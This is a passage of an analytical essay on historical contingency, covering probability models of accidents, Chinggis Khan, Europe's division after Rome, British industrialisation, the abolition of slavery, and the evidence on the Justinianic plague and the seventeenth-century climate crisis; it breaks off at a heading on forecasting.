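The argument that the effects of accidents and individuals cancel out rests on an analogy with physics. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in a gas, but the pressure is steady because vast numbers of molecules strike the walls independently and their differences average out.

Suppose that each of *N* people pushes some outcome up or down by one unit, with an equal chance of either. If they act independently, the average push will typically differ from zero by about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 for a hundred people and 0.001 for a million. This is why the number of marriages in a large country usually changes little from one year to the next, although every marriage depends on private accidents.

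In ACOUP, Bret Devereaux rejects the analogy between people and molecules because people are not interchangeable. He compares them to used cars, since two Honda Civics of the same year may have had very different accidents and repairs. But averaging can work even when people differ, as insurers' forecasts do for customers who vary in age, health and habits. It requires that the influences are independent, that none is large compared with the total, and that their effects add up without feedback. These conditions often fail in history.

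People who read the same news, obey the same rulers and copy one another do not act independently. In a bank run, for example, thousands of depositors react to the same rumour. If any two people's pushes on an outcome have a correlation of just 0.01, the average push will typically be about a tenth the size of a typical individual push, however large the group. The pushes of a million such people therefore average out no better than those of a hundred independent people.

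Some people also have far more influence than others. If one person has a fifth of all the influence, the average will typically move by at least a fifth of a unit, whatever everyone else does. Charles I had this kind of influence when he decided to fight the Scots, and the independent decisions of English farmers could not cancel out his, however many farmers there were.

### When early differences grow

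The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple process in which early accidents never cancel out. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. A person repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn now holds two reds and one black, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The results stay evenly spread as the process continues. After 100 draws, the urn is equally likely to have gained any number of reds from 0 to 100.

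In each run, the share of reds eventually settles. Once there are 1,000 balls in the urn, another draw changes the share by less than 0.1 percentage points. But different runs settle at different shares, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, whereas the share of heads in tosses of a fair coin always approaches half. The early draws have the most effect. If the first ball drawn is red, there is a 75% chance that reds will end up in the majority, and if the first three are red, the chance is 94%.

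There was no deep reason why red had to dominate an urn that holds steady at 80% red after ten thousand draws, though someone who saw only that urn might look for one. A long, stable trend is therefore weak evidence that its outcome was inevitable, unless the same outcome also appeared in other places that developed separately.

If we instead add a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, the share of reds returns towards half, whatever happened at the start. So to judge whether an accident will have lasting effects, we need to know whether the process reinforces early differences or counteracts them.

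### Timing, form and occurrence

People who call an event contingent can mean that a small change might have made it happen earlier or later (contingency of timing), made it happen in a different way (contingency of form), or prevented it altogether.

A single change can delay one event, alter another and prevent a third. Bennett's *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories* describes a computer model of states and nomadic confederations in Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. In one experiment, Bennett placed the first farming states in the Mekong and Ganges valleys instead of along the Nile, in Mesopotamia and on the Yellow River. Very large empires then appeared in Europe about 600 years later than they otherwise would have, the first Chinese empire grew from the south, and no Persian empire arose. The experiment illustrates the point more than it tests it, because moving the first states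 is not a small accident, and because Bennett gave the model the real dates and locations of the nomadic threats that drive much of it.

### Chinggis Khan

Devereaux's main example of an individual who changed the large outcome is Temujin, who took the title Chinggis Khan in 1206 after uniting the peoples of the Mongolian steppe. Devereaux argues that Temujin himself was the only new factor in his conquests and that the other conditions were old. Nomads had had the technology for their way of war for about two thousand years. China had been divided several times before, and the steppe had nearly always been divided. The social institutions that Temujin used or destroyed were centuries old.

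Devereaux thinks that the effects of the Mongol conquest depended on how complete it was, though others came close to matching it, including two he mentions, Attila the Hun and Seljuk, whose dynasty conquered much of the Middle East. In his account, gunpowder and the Black Death seem to have moved west along routes that the Mongols opened, and the later closing of those routes encouraged Europeans to explore by sea. He also doubts that anyone else would have taken Temujin's place. The nearest rival, Jamukha, wanted to preserve the old Mongol hierarchy, whereas Temujin broke up the clans and promoted men on merit.

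The contrast with Jamukha is good evidence that Temujin's personality affected how the Mongols organised themselves. It is less clear that what they achieved was new. In the sixth century the Türks built an empire that reached from Manchuria to the Black Sea, and in 568 their envoys arrived in Constantinople hoping to sell silk. Their empire soon split, and they never conquered China or Persia, but a single power with an interest in trade had controlled most of the steppe. Some of the later effects might also have happened without the Mongols. Plague, for example, had already reached the Mediterranean in 541.

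Devereaux asks how we know that no potential Temujin died in some minor dispute around AD 100. We don't know, but the more such men there were, the more likely it was that one would eventually succeed. Suppose each generation had a 1% chance of producing someone who would unite the whole steppe. The chance of at least one such person in two thousand years, or about eighty generations, would be about 55%. But if Temujin had died as a boy, and firearms had ended the nomads' advantage three hundred years later, the chance of someone replacing him in that time would be only about 11%.

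So steppe conditions may have made a great conqueror fairly likely at some point, even if nobody would have replaced this one. This is a minor problem for a historian who wants to describe the steppe over two millennia, but a much bigger one for anyone who wants to use general laws to predict what will happen in a particular century.

### Why nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire

Accidents seem to have mattered less to Europe's political divisions after Rome. In *Escape from Rome*, Scheidel estimates that the Romans ruled more than 80% of Europe's population and that no later power in Europe ruled more than about 20%. In China, by contrast, new dynasties repeatedly rebuilt a large empire.

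Scheidel looked for moments when a small change could have led to a different result. According to Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, Scheidel's two rules were to change as little of the real history as possible and not to let his argument depend on the change's knock-on effects.

When Scheidel applied this method to Rome's rise, he found only a short period in which something could have stopped it. Alexander the Great might have turned west in the late fourth century BC and upset the balance of power in Italy. By the end of the third century, Rome could raise so many soldiers that hardly any small change would have stopped its rise. Scheidel thinks even Hannibal's invasion was unlikely to do so. Koyama notes that Hannibal failed three times to take Nola, a much smaller city than Rome.

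Scheidel then examined seven periods in which someone might have built a comparable empire in Europe, from Justinian's reconquest of Italy and North Africa in the sixth century to Napoleon's wars. He concluded that no small change was likely to have produced one. Justinian's successors faced plague and new invasions without the manpower of the early Romans. Mongol armies needed about ten horses for every man, which they could not have maintained in western Europe. Scheidel told Stanford News (2019) that the Romans could defeat other societies one at a time, while later conquerors faced a continent full of competing states. By the early modern period, any ruler who came close to dominating Europe could expect the others to ally against him, which pushed the continent back towards balance, as adding a ball of the opposite colour does in the urn.

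The ban on knock-on effects makes the outcome look more stable than it may have been. Koyama reports that critics found the rule too restrictive, and replies that Scheidel only needed to show that the chance of a new empire was low and falling. But accidents often change large outcomes through their knock-on effects, so a method that excludes them misses many ways Europe could have developed differently. Low chances also add up. If conquerors had an independent 5% chance of success in each of the seven periods, the chance of at least one success would be about 30%.

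It would be better to run European history many times, which is possible only in a model. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) divides the map into small cells that all begin as separate states. Wars start and end partly by chance, with odds that depend on geography, and the results of each war carry over into the next. The exact borders vary between runs, but China tends to unite and Europe tends to stay divided. Either mountains or the location of fertile land is enough to produce this difference. Northern China has one large productive plain, while Europe has several separate productive areas. The difference disappears only when the model neutralises both factors.

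The model's result supports Scheidel's conclusion while allowing for knock-on effects. The team knew which pattern it had to explain, so the support isn't fully independent, and the model leaves out religion and language. But the result suggests that Europe's division needed no special luck. If so, the Roman Empire was the anomaly, as Scheidel also thinks.

### Why Rome did not industrialise

Scheidel thinks this division was the most important precondition for modern economic growth, partly because thinkers and inventors whom one ruler persecuted could move to another country. Koyama finds this fairly persuasive but says that nobody can yet measure how much it mattered. Other explanations begin with conditions that were specific to Britain. Devereaux, in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?*, describes a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

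1. Britain had little forest left, so from the sixteenth century people increasingly heated their homes with coal.
2. They used up the coal near the surface. Miners dug deeper, and the mines filled with water.
3. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 could pump the water out. It wasted so much fuel that it was worth using only where coal was extremely cheap, as it was at a coal mine.
4. Because mine owners were using such engines, engineers had a reason to improve them. James Watt's versions, from 1776 onwards, were efficient and smooth enough to drive machinery elsewhere.
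5. By then British textile makers had the spinning jenny, which let one worker spin several threads at once. With more power, they could turn many more spindles.

European gunmakers had also spent about three centuries learning to make strong metal cylinders for cannon, and a steam engine needs a similar cylinder.

The Romans had none of these conditions. They burned some coal but mostly used wood, they spun thread by hand, and they had no use for pressure cylinders. Devereaux thinks that if someone had given them Newcomen's designs, they would have struggled to build the engine and had no profitable use for it. The Roman economy was unusually productive for its time because peace and a common currency encouraged trade and specialisation. This made it a better farming economy without bringing it closer to an industrial one, and the gains disappeared when the empire collapsed.

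This convincingly explains why Rome did not industrialise, but it is weaker evidence that industrialisation was unlikely anywhere. In growth models like Kremer's, a larger population has more ideas, so we should expect rapid growth somewhere eventually, whether or not it begins in a British coal mine. Devereaux says he can't rule out another route, though he has not seen a plausible one that doesn't simply move the same technologies elsewhere. His list of conditions may also make the outcome look less likely than it was, because routes that nobody took are harder to imagine.

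Coal may have been less essential at the start than Devereaux's sequence suggests. He says textile manufacturers first ran their machines on water power. A reader of his essay cited research estimating that replacing England's coal with firewood would have cost about 5% of national income. That would have been a heavy burden for a country where many people were poor, but it might have slowed industrialisation without preventing it. Growth would have become harder later because Britain had a limited number of good sites for watermills.

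People in several parts of the world invented farming separately, so it can't have depended on a single lucky accident. Industrialisation began once, in Britain, and then spread so fast that nobody else had time to start it independently. We therefore can't tell from its single origin whether it was a very rare accident or had become likely in several places and Britain was merely first.

Classical Greece, Song China and the Italian city-states, which Koyama mentions, offer a little more evidence. All of them grew rich without industrialising, so prosperity alone was not enough, but none had the science or metalworking of eighteenth-century Europe. The place and date of industrialisation therefore seem quite contingent. It seems more likely than not that industrialisation would have happened somewhere by now, but this is much harder to judge.

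### The end of slavery

Historians who study the abolition of slavery have to work largely from a single case, because most countries abolished it in one connected wave. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill asks whether abolition was like the use of electricity, which was more or less bound to spread once people had the idea, or like the wearing of neckties, which became almost universal but could easily not have. Relying heavily on the historian Christopher Brown, he argues that abolition may well have been contingent.

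*Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) explains that for most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the slave trade at all would have considered it unalterable. A small group of activists in London began to campaign against it in the late 1780s, and the movement spread faster than anyone could have predicted.

Brown told 80,000 Hours that the most unlikely step toward abolition was the creation of a movement. People had doubted the morality of slavery since ancient times but had never organised to abolish it everywhere. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown argues that the American Revolution made the movement possible. The British and the American rebels blamed each other for slavery, which made a political issue of a practice the elite had preferred not to discuss.

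Brown thinks abolition became far more likely once the movement existed, though its timing still depended on unrelated politics. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, after the death of the prime minister, William Pitt, had brought several opponents of the trade into office. It voted to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833, soon after the Reform Act had changed who sat in the Commons. But the campaigners kept lobbying for nearly fifty years and could have waited for another opportunity if they had missed one of these, so these political changes probably affected when abolition happened more than whether it did.

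Ege Erdil took the opposite view in his debate with Patel about how far people today can influence the values of a distant future with AI. Erdil argued that industrialisation changed people's values and made slavery inefficient, so it would have ended even without the abolitionists. He pointed out that Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s, although Britain could not have forced it to. He did accept that an accident a thousand years ago could have changed which languages people speak or which religions they follow.

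The claim about inefficiency fits the evidence poorly. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable, and the British abolition movement began when the slave trade was at its height. Industrialisation also increased demand for the cotton that enslaved people grew, and their number in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Industrial economies can use coerced labour on a huge scale, at least for a time, as Nazi Germany did in the 1940s when it forced millions of people to work in its factories and on its farms.

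Brown outlined a better economic argument, although he finds it too crude. Economic growth and wider voting rights gave political influence to fairly well-off people who owned no slaves and had little reason to protect slaveholders' privileges. Parliament could then have voted to abolish slavery even while it remained profitable for slaveholders. This would make abolition more likely in countries where such people gained power, but it would not explain Russia, where the tsar made the decision. He acted after losing the Crimean War and while he feared a peasant revolt. Educated Russians also knew about abolition elsewhere, so Russia was not an entirely separate case.

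Stronger evidence that abolition was likely would come from movements that began independently. Vermont's constitution of 1777 prohibited adult slavery, and Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, seven years before the London campaigners founded their society. In 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolt that ended slavery there. So abolition did not depend entirely on one group in London. But the early campaigns in Britain and Pennsylvania were not fully independent, because Quakers were central to both and the American Revolution influenced both. Abolition could also be reversed, as when Napoleon's forces reimposed slavery in Guadeloupe in 1802, eight years after France had abolished it in its colonies.

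Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* complains that MacAskill credits moral change for the end of slavery and neglects revolution, war and government payments to slaveowners. The criticism is fair, since Britain paid its slaveowners £20 million, and slavery in the United States ended through a civil war from which the South might have emerged as a separate country. These facts make the timing of abolition look more contingent, but they also mean that it could have come about in more than one way.

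Brown's statements vary in strength. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable, and adds that he is not calling it unlikely or highly contingent. The weaker claim is easier to defend. The evidence suggests that industrial growth alone would not have ended slavery anywhere near as early as it actually ended, but nobody can say with confidence what would have happened by 2000.

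### How finely to describe the outcome

Some of these disagreements would shrink if people said exactly which outcome they meant. Brown thinks that if Thomas Clarkson, a leading British campaigner, had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one. Clarkson could therefore have been essential to the campaign that took place but much less important to whether there was one at all. Similarly, it is much easier to imagine Parliament failing to abolish the slave trade in 1807 than failing to abolish it at all in the nineteenth century.

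Devereaux suggests that Temujin's career may have been one of the many necessary causes of the modern rule that airline pilots and air traffic controllers must learn a form of English. International aviation needs some common language, because misunderstandings between pilots and controllers can be fatal, but the choice of English could easily depend on medieval accidents. Few people in 1158 would have expected English to become the world's common language, since even the English nobility spoke French.

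How much accidents and individuals matter depends on the case. They usually matter more to the details of an outcome than to its broad outline, and more where early differences reinforce themselves than where rivals or institutions counteract them. An accident that affects only timing can still matter greatly to the people who live through it. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 applied to about 800,000 enslaved people. If Parliament had passed it fifty years later, most of them would have died in slavery.

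## Joining the two scales: plague, climate and political crisis

An epidemic or a volcanic eruption is an accident to the government that suffers it, but it can affect a whole continent for decades. A historian who blames one for the fall of a state has to show how it disrupted particular harvests, tax offices and armies. Historians have tried to do this for the Roman Empire and for the wars and revolts of the seventeenth century, but still disagree about both.

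### Harper's explanation of Rome's fall

In *The Fate of Rome* (2017), the historian Kyle Harper argues that climate and disease did much to bring down the empire. He connects them to its political history in five steps:

1. From about 200 BC to AD 150 the Mediterranean was unusually warm, wet and stable. Harvests were good, and the empire grew.
2. Busy trade routes and crowded cities helped diseases to spread. In the 160s the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, began to kill people in large numbers.
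3. Drought and another epidemic, the Plague of Cyprian, came around 250, when invasions and civil wars nearly broke up the empire.
4. The empire recovered, but in the fourth century drought on the steppe drove the Huns west. They pushed the Goths across the Roman frontier, and the western half of the empire collapsed in the fifth century.
5. Volcanic eruptions in 536 and 540 cooled the climate, and bubonic plague arrived in 541. The surviving eastern half lost so many taxpayers and recruits that it could not hold the western lands Justinian had reconquered, or later keep Syria and Egypt from Arab armies.

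In *Why Rome actually fell*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Harper points out that Justinian had retaken North Africa and most of Italy when the plague struck in 541. He thinks that without the plague, a Roman state that included Italy, Africa and probably Spain could well have survived. The plague came too late to explain the end of the western empire, whose last emperor had lost his throne in 476.

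The dates support this only in part. Justinian's general Belisarius took the Gothic capital, Ravenna, in 540, but the Persians sacked Antioch the same year, so Justinian had to fight on two fronts. In 541 the Goths chose a new king, Totila. He was winning battles by the spring of 542, so the reconquest was already in trouble, probably before the plague reached Italy. Justinian's armies still defeated the Goths by 554, and they also captured part of southern Spain. The plague may have made all this slower and more expensive, but we would need evidence about recruits and pay to show it.

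In their three-part review, *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*, Haldon, Elton and colleagues accept that historians should take the environment into account, but object to how Harper uses and combines his sources and climate data. They say he overlooked a major controversy about the Antonine plague. Estimates of its death toll range from about 2% of the empire's people to about a third, so a reader who sees only the high figures will find the second step much more convincing than it is. In the last part of the review, they argue that Harper's chapter on the sixth century relies more on rhetoric than evidence, and that he gives too little weight to human decisions.

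The complaint about human decisions is slightly unfair to Harper, who told Patel only that climate and disease "play a part". But it does identify a gap in the argument. Each step assumes that a shock weakened the state, but governments can also respond by changing taxes, recruitment or borders. The eastern empire lived with recurrent plague for two centuries and survived until 1453. It lost Syria and Egypt about a hundred years after the first outbreak, soon after the Persian war of 602 to 628. To blame the plague for those losses, a historian has to trace its effects through that century and separate them from those of the war.

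### Looking for millions of deaths

The fifth step depends heavily on how many people the plague killed. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* uses "maximalists" for those who believe it killed between a quarter and half of the eastern empire's people within a few years. Their estimates of the death toll range from 15 million to 100 million. The highest can't be right, because if 100 million people were half the empire, its population would have been 200 million, about what historians usually estimate for the whole world at that time.

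In *The Justinianic Plague: An Inconsequential Pandemic?* (2019), Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues reasoned that such losses should show up in records unrelated to the plague. The team, which included three of Harper's reviewers, preferred evidence with exact dates so that it could compare the years before and after 541.

Mordechai (2020) reports in *Did the Justinianic Plague kill millions of people in antiquity?* that none of these records changed direction when the plague arrived. People kept writing papyri and carving inscriptions in similar quantities, and coins continued to circulate. Graves with more than one body became more common, but the increase had started well before 541. Cereal pollen in lake beds did not decline. The team also examined the surviving texts on each of eighteen outbreaks and found that most contained only a few words about the plague and described few or no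 symptoms.

Each kind of evidence can reveal something about the deaths, but none of them gives a death rate for the empire.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it can't give a death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness accounts | Deaths were far above normal where the writer lived | The numbers are rough, and most writers lived in cities |
| Laws | What officials thought was going wrong | Officials might be describing one city or one trade |
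| Coins | Whether the state had trouble paying its bills | Coins outlast their owners, and wars also cost money |
| Papyri and inscriptions | Whether people kept doing business and building | They survive from few places, and deaths create paperwork about inheritance |
| Graves with several bodies | Several people may have died together | Famine, violence and family custom can have the same result |
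| Pollen | Whether people kept farming as much land | Survivors can take over their neighbours' fields |
| Plague DNA | A buried person carried the disease | Researchers test only selected graves, and DNA often decays |

The pollen is probably the best evidence against the maximalists, because the method has detected population loss elsewhere. In 2022 Adam Izdebski, a member of the 2019 team, and other colleagues used pollen from 261 sites to study the Black Death. Cereal pollen fell sharply in some regions of Europe but held steady or rose in others. If half the people of the eastern empire had died in the 540s, we would expect at least some sites there to show a similar fall. However, researchers usually can't date a layer of lake mud more precisely than to within a few decades, so they could miss a brief decline in farming.

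The evidence rules out smaller losses much less clearly. If the plague killed half the people in a fifth of the districts and nobody elsewhere, the empire would lose 10% of its population. If the number of documents also fell by 10%, ordinary variation could easily hide the drop.

Mordechai and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they write that there is no more basis for a 50% loss of population than for a 0.1% loss. In an empire of 30 million people, 0.1% would be 30,000 deaths. The historian Procopius, who was in Constantinople in 542, reported 5,000 deaths a day there, and later more than 10,000. At 5,000 a day, the capital alone would have lost 30,000 people in six days. His figures are rough, since 10,000 deaths a day would empty a city of half a million in fifty days. But he would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for 0.1% to be possible.

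Harper infers the death toll from how shocked people were. He estimates that 3 or 4% of Romans died in a normal year, so an epidemic that horrified them must have killed several times as many. This is sensible, but the same shock could fit a toll of three times normal or fifteen times, and the evidence covers only the places where the witnesses lived. If 2 million of the empire's 30 million people lived in large cities, and half of them died while the countryside escaped, the overall toll would be only about 3%. The size of the catastrophe therefore depends mainly on what happened in the countryside.

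### Laws that mention the plague

Peter Sarris, a historian at Cambridge, has defended the older view of the plague for two decades. In *Justinianic plague origins and effects* (2002), he argued that the coinage is evidence of a crisis in imperial finances, most likely caused by a steep fall in population. He answered the sceptics in *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* (2021). According to the University of Cambridge summary of this article, he thinks it is crude to count the words that ancient authors spent on the plague. Procopius interrupted a long military history to describe it, which Sarris considers more significant than the length of the passage.

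Sarris also emphasises laws that mention the plague. In March 542 Justinian tried to support the bankers, writing that death had spread to every region. In 544 he tried to control wages and prices, and complained that workers who should have learned from God's punishment had become greedy instead.

The law of 544 is strong evidence of a shortage of labour. It came two years after the outbreak in the capital, mentions the plague, and describes workers asking for higher wages, as we would expect if many others had died. The English government also tried to hold down wages in 1349, during the Black Death. But Justinian's law doesn't show how many workers had died, or whether farm labourers far from Constantinople were also asking for more.

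His other evidence has more possible explanations. Justinian issued far fewer laws after 546, but his output had peaked in the late 530s, and Tribonian, his chief legal official, died around 542. The government introduced lighter gold coins and reduced the weight of its copper ones. It was also fighting Persia and the Goths, which would have strained its finances even without the plague.

Sarris also makes the good point that an epidemic can be severe even if the state survives it. This helps his case against the sceptics, who note that Justinian's building programme and wars continued, but it helps Harper less. If the government responded as rationally as Sarris says, the plague is less likely to explain by itself why a later government lost Syria and Egypt.

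### What DNA adds

Plague leaves no distinctive marks on bones, so researchers look for the DNA of the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*, usually in teeth. Geneticists have found it in sixth-century graves in Germany, France, Spain and England. The English find came from Edix Hill, a rural cemetery in Cambridgeshire, so the plague reached some of the countryside. Singer (2024), in *Contextualising Edix Hill*, accepts that the find proves plague was in Britain, but complains that earlier studies ignored the British archaeological and written evidence around it.

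In 2025, *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic* reported the plague bacterium in teeth from a mass grave at Jerash, in modern Jordan. This was the first such find in the eastern Mediterranean, where the written sources say the pandemic began. The victims carried nearly identical strains, which suggests that they died in a single outbreak. Their deaths date to between about 550 and 660, so this was probably one of the pandemic's later outbreaks.

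At Jerash, the grave shows that many people died at about the same time, and the DNA makes plague the likely cause. To estimate the town's death rate, researchers would also need to know its population and how many of the dead were buried elsewhere.

Geneticists don't choose graves at random. *Ancient Yersinia pestis genomes from across Western Europe reveal early diversification* (Keller and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for graves holding two or more people, and reports samples from 79 people in 46 burials in Bavaria and Austria. This method is good for finding plague but not for estimating how many people it killed. If a cemetery has 200 graves, ten of which hold several bodies, and five of those ten contain plague DNA, we can't conclude that plague killed half the village, because nobody has tested the other 190.

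The sceptics also misuse the number of finds. In *Plague, Paleogenetics, and the Boundaries of the Discipline of History*, Mordechai and Eisenberg (2020) contrast fewer than fifty identified cases with the millions of supposed deaths. But the number of cases depends on how many teeth researchers test and how well the DNA has survived. Researchers have also identified only a tiny share of the Black Death's victims, though that epidemic killed tens of millions. Hendrik Poinar, a geneticist on the 2019 team, argues more fairly in Princeton University's *Maybe the first plague wasn’t that bad, say researchers* (2019) that finding the bacterium does not in itself prove a catastrophe.

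*Temporal shifts in polygenic traits track major epidemics in Western Eurasia*, an April 2026 study of human DNA, reports that genetic variants related to infectious disease changed in frequency in late antiquity, and suggests that the plague could be the reason. Large migrations in the same centuries could also have changed which variants were common. The study's figure of 25 to 100 million deaths comes from earlier work.

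The empire seems unlikely to have lost half its people, mainly because of the pollen evidence, but a trivial loss is hard to reconcile with Procopius and the law of 544. The loss could have been almost anywhere from a few per cent to perhaps a quarter. If it was near the low end, Harper's fifth step would fail.

### Europe's cold century

Records are far better for the seventeenth century, when wars, famines and revolts were so common that historians speak of a "General Crisis". Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *The causality analysis of climate change and large-scale human crisis*, attribute the crisis to cold. They collected sixteen data series for 1500–1800, most for Europe, including temperature, grain yields, prices, wages, wars and population.

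In this explanation, cold shortened the growing season and reduced the harvest while the population was still rising. Grain became expensive and wages bought less. Hunger led to famine and unrest, and unrest led to war. All of these caused migration, which spread disease. The population then fell, food became more plentiful for the survivors, and the crisis eased when the climate grew milder.

The figures seem consistent with a link between cooling and crisis. Between 1560 and 1660 the average temperature was about one standard deviation below that of the previous sixty years. Wars became 41% more frequent, and people grew about 2 centimetres shorter in the late sixteenth century. From 1620 to 1650, wars killed more than twelve times as many people a year as they had between 1500 and 1619. Europe's population fell to 105 million in 1650.

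Zhang and colleagues compared every series with every other and found that all 120 correlations were statistically significant, but they had first smoothed the data to remove swings shorter than about forty years. Describing each forty-year swing takes about two values, so three hundred years of smoothed data contain only around fifteen independent values. A correlation of 0.12 would be significant at the usual 5% level with 300 independent values, but with fifteen it would have to be above 0.51. They do not mention a correction for this in the main text. Conley and Kelly found the same problem in data from neighbouring places, whereas here it arises between neighbouring years.

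The series also share one large swing, in which conditions worsened from about 1560 and improved after about 1650. Anything else with the same timing would correlate with them just as well. Europe's religious wars are an obvious candidate, since France's began in 1562, the Dutch revolt followed a few years later, and the Thirty Years War ended in 1648. We can't determine from the correlations whether cold or religion did more to cause the fighting.

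To test the order of events, Zhang and his co-authors used Granger causality, a method for checking whether one series can be predicted better by adding another's past values to its own. Where necessary, they analysed changes in a series instead of its levels (differencing), which guards against some false results from shared trends. All seventeen links in their chain passed the test. The evidence was very strong for the effect of temperature on crops and tree growth, but much weaker for the effect of food on unrest (*p* = 0.024).

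Granger causality tests need good annual data. Nobody counted Europe's population every year, so researchers fill in most of the values between estimates, which makes neighbouring years look more predictable than they were. The tests also can't rule out a third cause. If a religious quarrel disrupted farming one year and led to war the next, food prices would help to predict the war without causing it.

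Zhang's team then used grain prices to identify earlier crises. They set the threshold at the price in 1560, when they thought the seventeenth-century crisis began, so the model was bound to get that starting date roughly right. It also identified a crisis from 1264 to 1359, which is more impressive. But it classified 1653 to 1800 as a time of harmony, although the French Revolution began in 1789.

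The French Revolution also helps distinguish this theory from Goldstone's. Both predict trouble in the early seventeenth century, when the population had grown and the climate had cooled. In the late eighteenth century the population was growing again, but Zhang's data show a generally mild climate. Goldstone's theory predicts the new wave of revolutions. Zhang and colleagues answer that trade, emigration and industry prevented a general crisis. That may explain why the population didn't collapse, but not why there were revolutions.

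### From Europe to Prague and Palermo

Zhang and colleagues say they prefer general trends to particular events. They argue that an explanation suited to one scale will probably not suit another. Their best argument is that social causes can't explain why crises struck very different countries at the same time. The Ming dynasty in China fell in 1644, two years after civil war broke out in England, and a quarrel over a Scottish prayer book could not have caused both.

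But if cold caused wars by making food scarce, it had to do so in particular places. In May 1618 Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of the king's governors out of a window, which set off the Thirty Years War. They were quarrelling about Protestant churches and royal power. German prices rose most sharply in the early 1620s, after the fighting had started, partly because rulers debased their coins to pay for the war. Here the war did more to raise prices than high prices did to cause the war. This matters for the European totals because the Thirty Years War accounts for so many of the deaths.

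Palermo fits the theory much better. In May 1647, after a bad harvest, the Sicilian city's authorities reduced the size of the standard loaf, and crowds rioted. A count of European conflicts would include both Prague and Palermo, but we can follow the steps from the harvest to the violence only in Palermo.

Geoffrey Parker tries to combine the two scales in *Global Crisis* (2013), which covers revolts and wars from Ireland to China. He agrees that the cold did enormous harm, but he puts much of the blame on rulers who kept fighting and raising taxes when harvests failed. He mainly contrasts them with Japan, which had a serious rebellion in 1637–38 and a famine in the early 1640s. The government ordered relief and stayed out of foreign wars, and no civil war followed.

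Parker's explanation allows for different results in the same climate, but it is vulnerable to hindsight, since whether a king's policy looks reckless or firm depends on whether his subjects rebelled. A better test would be to compare governments by something measurable, such as how much they raised taxes after a bad harvest, before checking which ones faced revolts.

### The places that did well

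The Dutch Republic became one of the richest societies in the world during these cold decades. Its merchants bought grain around the Baltic, stored it in Amsterdam and sold it where harvests had failed, so a shortage elsewhere could increase their profits. In *The Frigid Golden Age* (2018), the historian Dagomar Degroot argues that the weather sometimes helped the Dutch in war too. Easterly winds became more common later in the century and gave Dutch fleets an advantage over the English.

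Zhang and colleagues mention that trading countries escaped the crisis because their food supply did not shrink much. This is plausible for the Dutch, but it needs testing against other trading states. Venice also imported grain, yet plague killed about a third of the city's people in 1630–31. The Dutch case also shows that war is a poor measure of crisis. The Dutch were at war with Spain for most of the years from 1568 to 1648, and their economy still grew.

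Degroot later joined a large group of historians and scientists to propose better methods. Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change*, argue that research in this field is biased towards disasters and often neglects how climate change differed from place to place. They want researchers to identify the mechanism by which climate affected a society, and to state how uncertain each part of the evidence is. From their case studies they describe five ways in which societies coped:

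- exploiting new opportunities
- relying on resilient sources of energy
- drawing on trade or an empire for supplies
- changing their institutions
- moving or reorganising their way of life

Under Justinian, parts of the eastern Mediterranean had more winter rain, which helped farmers grow cereals. Harper accepts that global cooling in this period probably made some areas wetter and others drier. So the drop in temperature alone doesn't show that a particular province went hungry.

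The collection by Degroot and colleagues has its own bias because it consists of societies that coped, so it can't show how often societies survived a worse climate.

### What local evidence has to show

Suppose revolts rose from four to eight a decade in the regions of Europe where the growing season shortened, and from three to six in the regions where it didn't. Revolts across the continent would have doubled as the climate cooled, but they would have doubled even where the season didn't shorten, so cooling would explain little or none of the increase. The case that cooling caused revolts would be much stronger if they had doubled only where the season shortened.

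This gives us a reasonable test for any large-scale cause. The cause should arrive before its supposed effect in the same place, and local records should show the steps between them. Places hit harder by the cause should usually show more of the effect. Where they don't, we need an explanation we can check, such as the grain in Amsterdam's warehouses, and it should also hold in other places.

Few cases will pass every part of this test, because the records are too poor. If the evidence for one step has disappeared, the cause may still be real, but we should be less confident about how much it mattered. The evidence that cold caused bad harvests and bread riots is fairly good, but the evidence that it was the main cause of the Thirty Years War is much weaker. The evidence also supports plague as a cause of labour shortages in Justinian's capital, but does not yet show that it contributed to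 the empire's later defeats.

More local studies could change this, and both sides of the plague dispute have good reason to want them. A large collection of sixth-century papyri survives from the Egyptian village of Aphrodito, including tax records and leases. If rents there fell after 541 because landlords couldn't find tenants, and did not fall in a village the plague had missed, historians could begin to estimate the plague's effect on the countryside. Plague DNA from a nearby cemetery would help confirm the cause, though DNA survives badly in hot ground.

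## What the record of forecasts shows

A forecaster usually has to name a probability by a fixed date, whereas historians of the plague can leave its death toll open until someone studies more villages. The forecaster also has to decide whether to begin with similar past cases or with the details of the case at hand. Researchers have been scoring people's political forecasts since the 1980s, so there is some evidence about which starting point works better.

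### The outside view and the inside view

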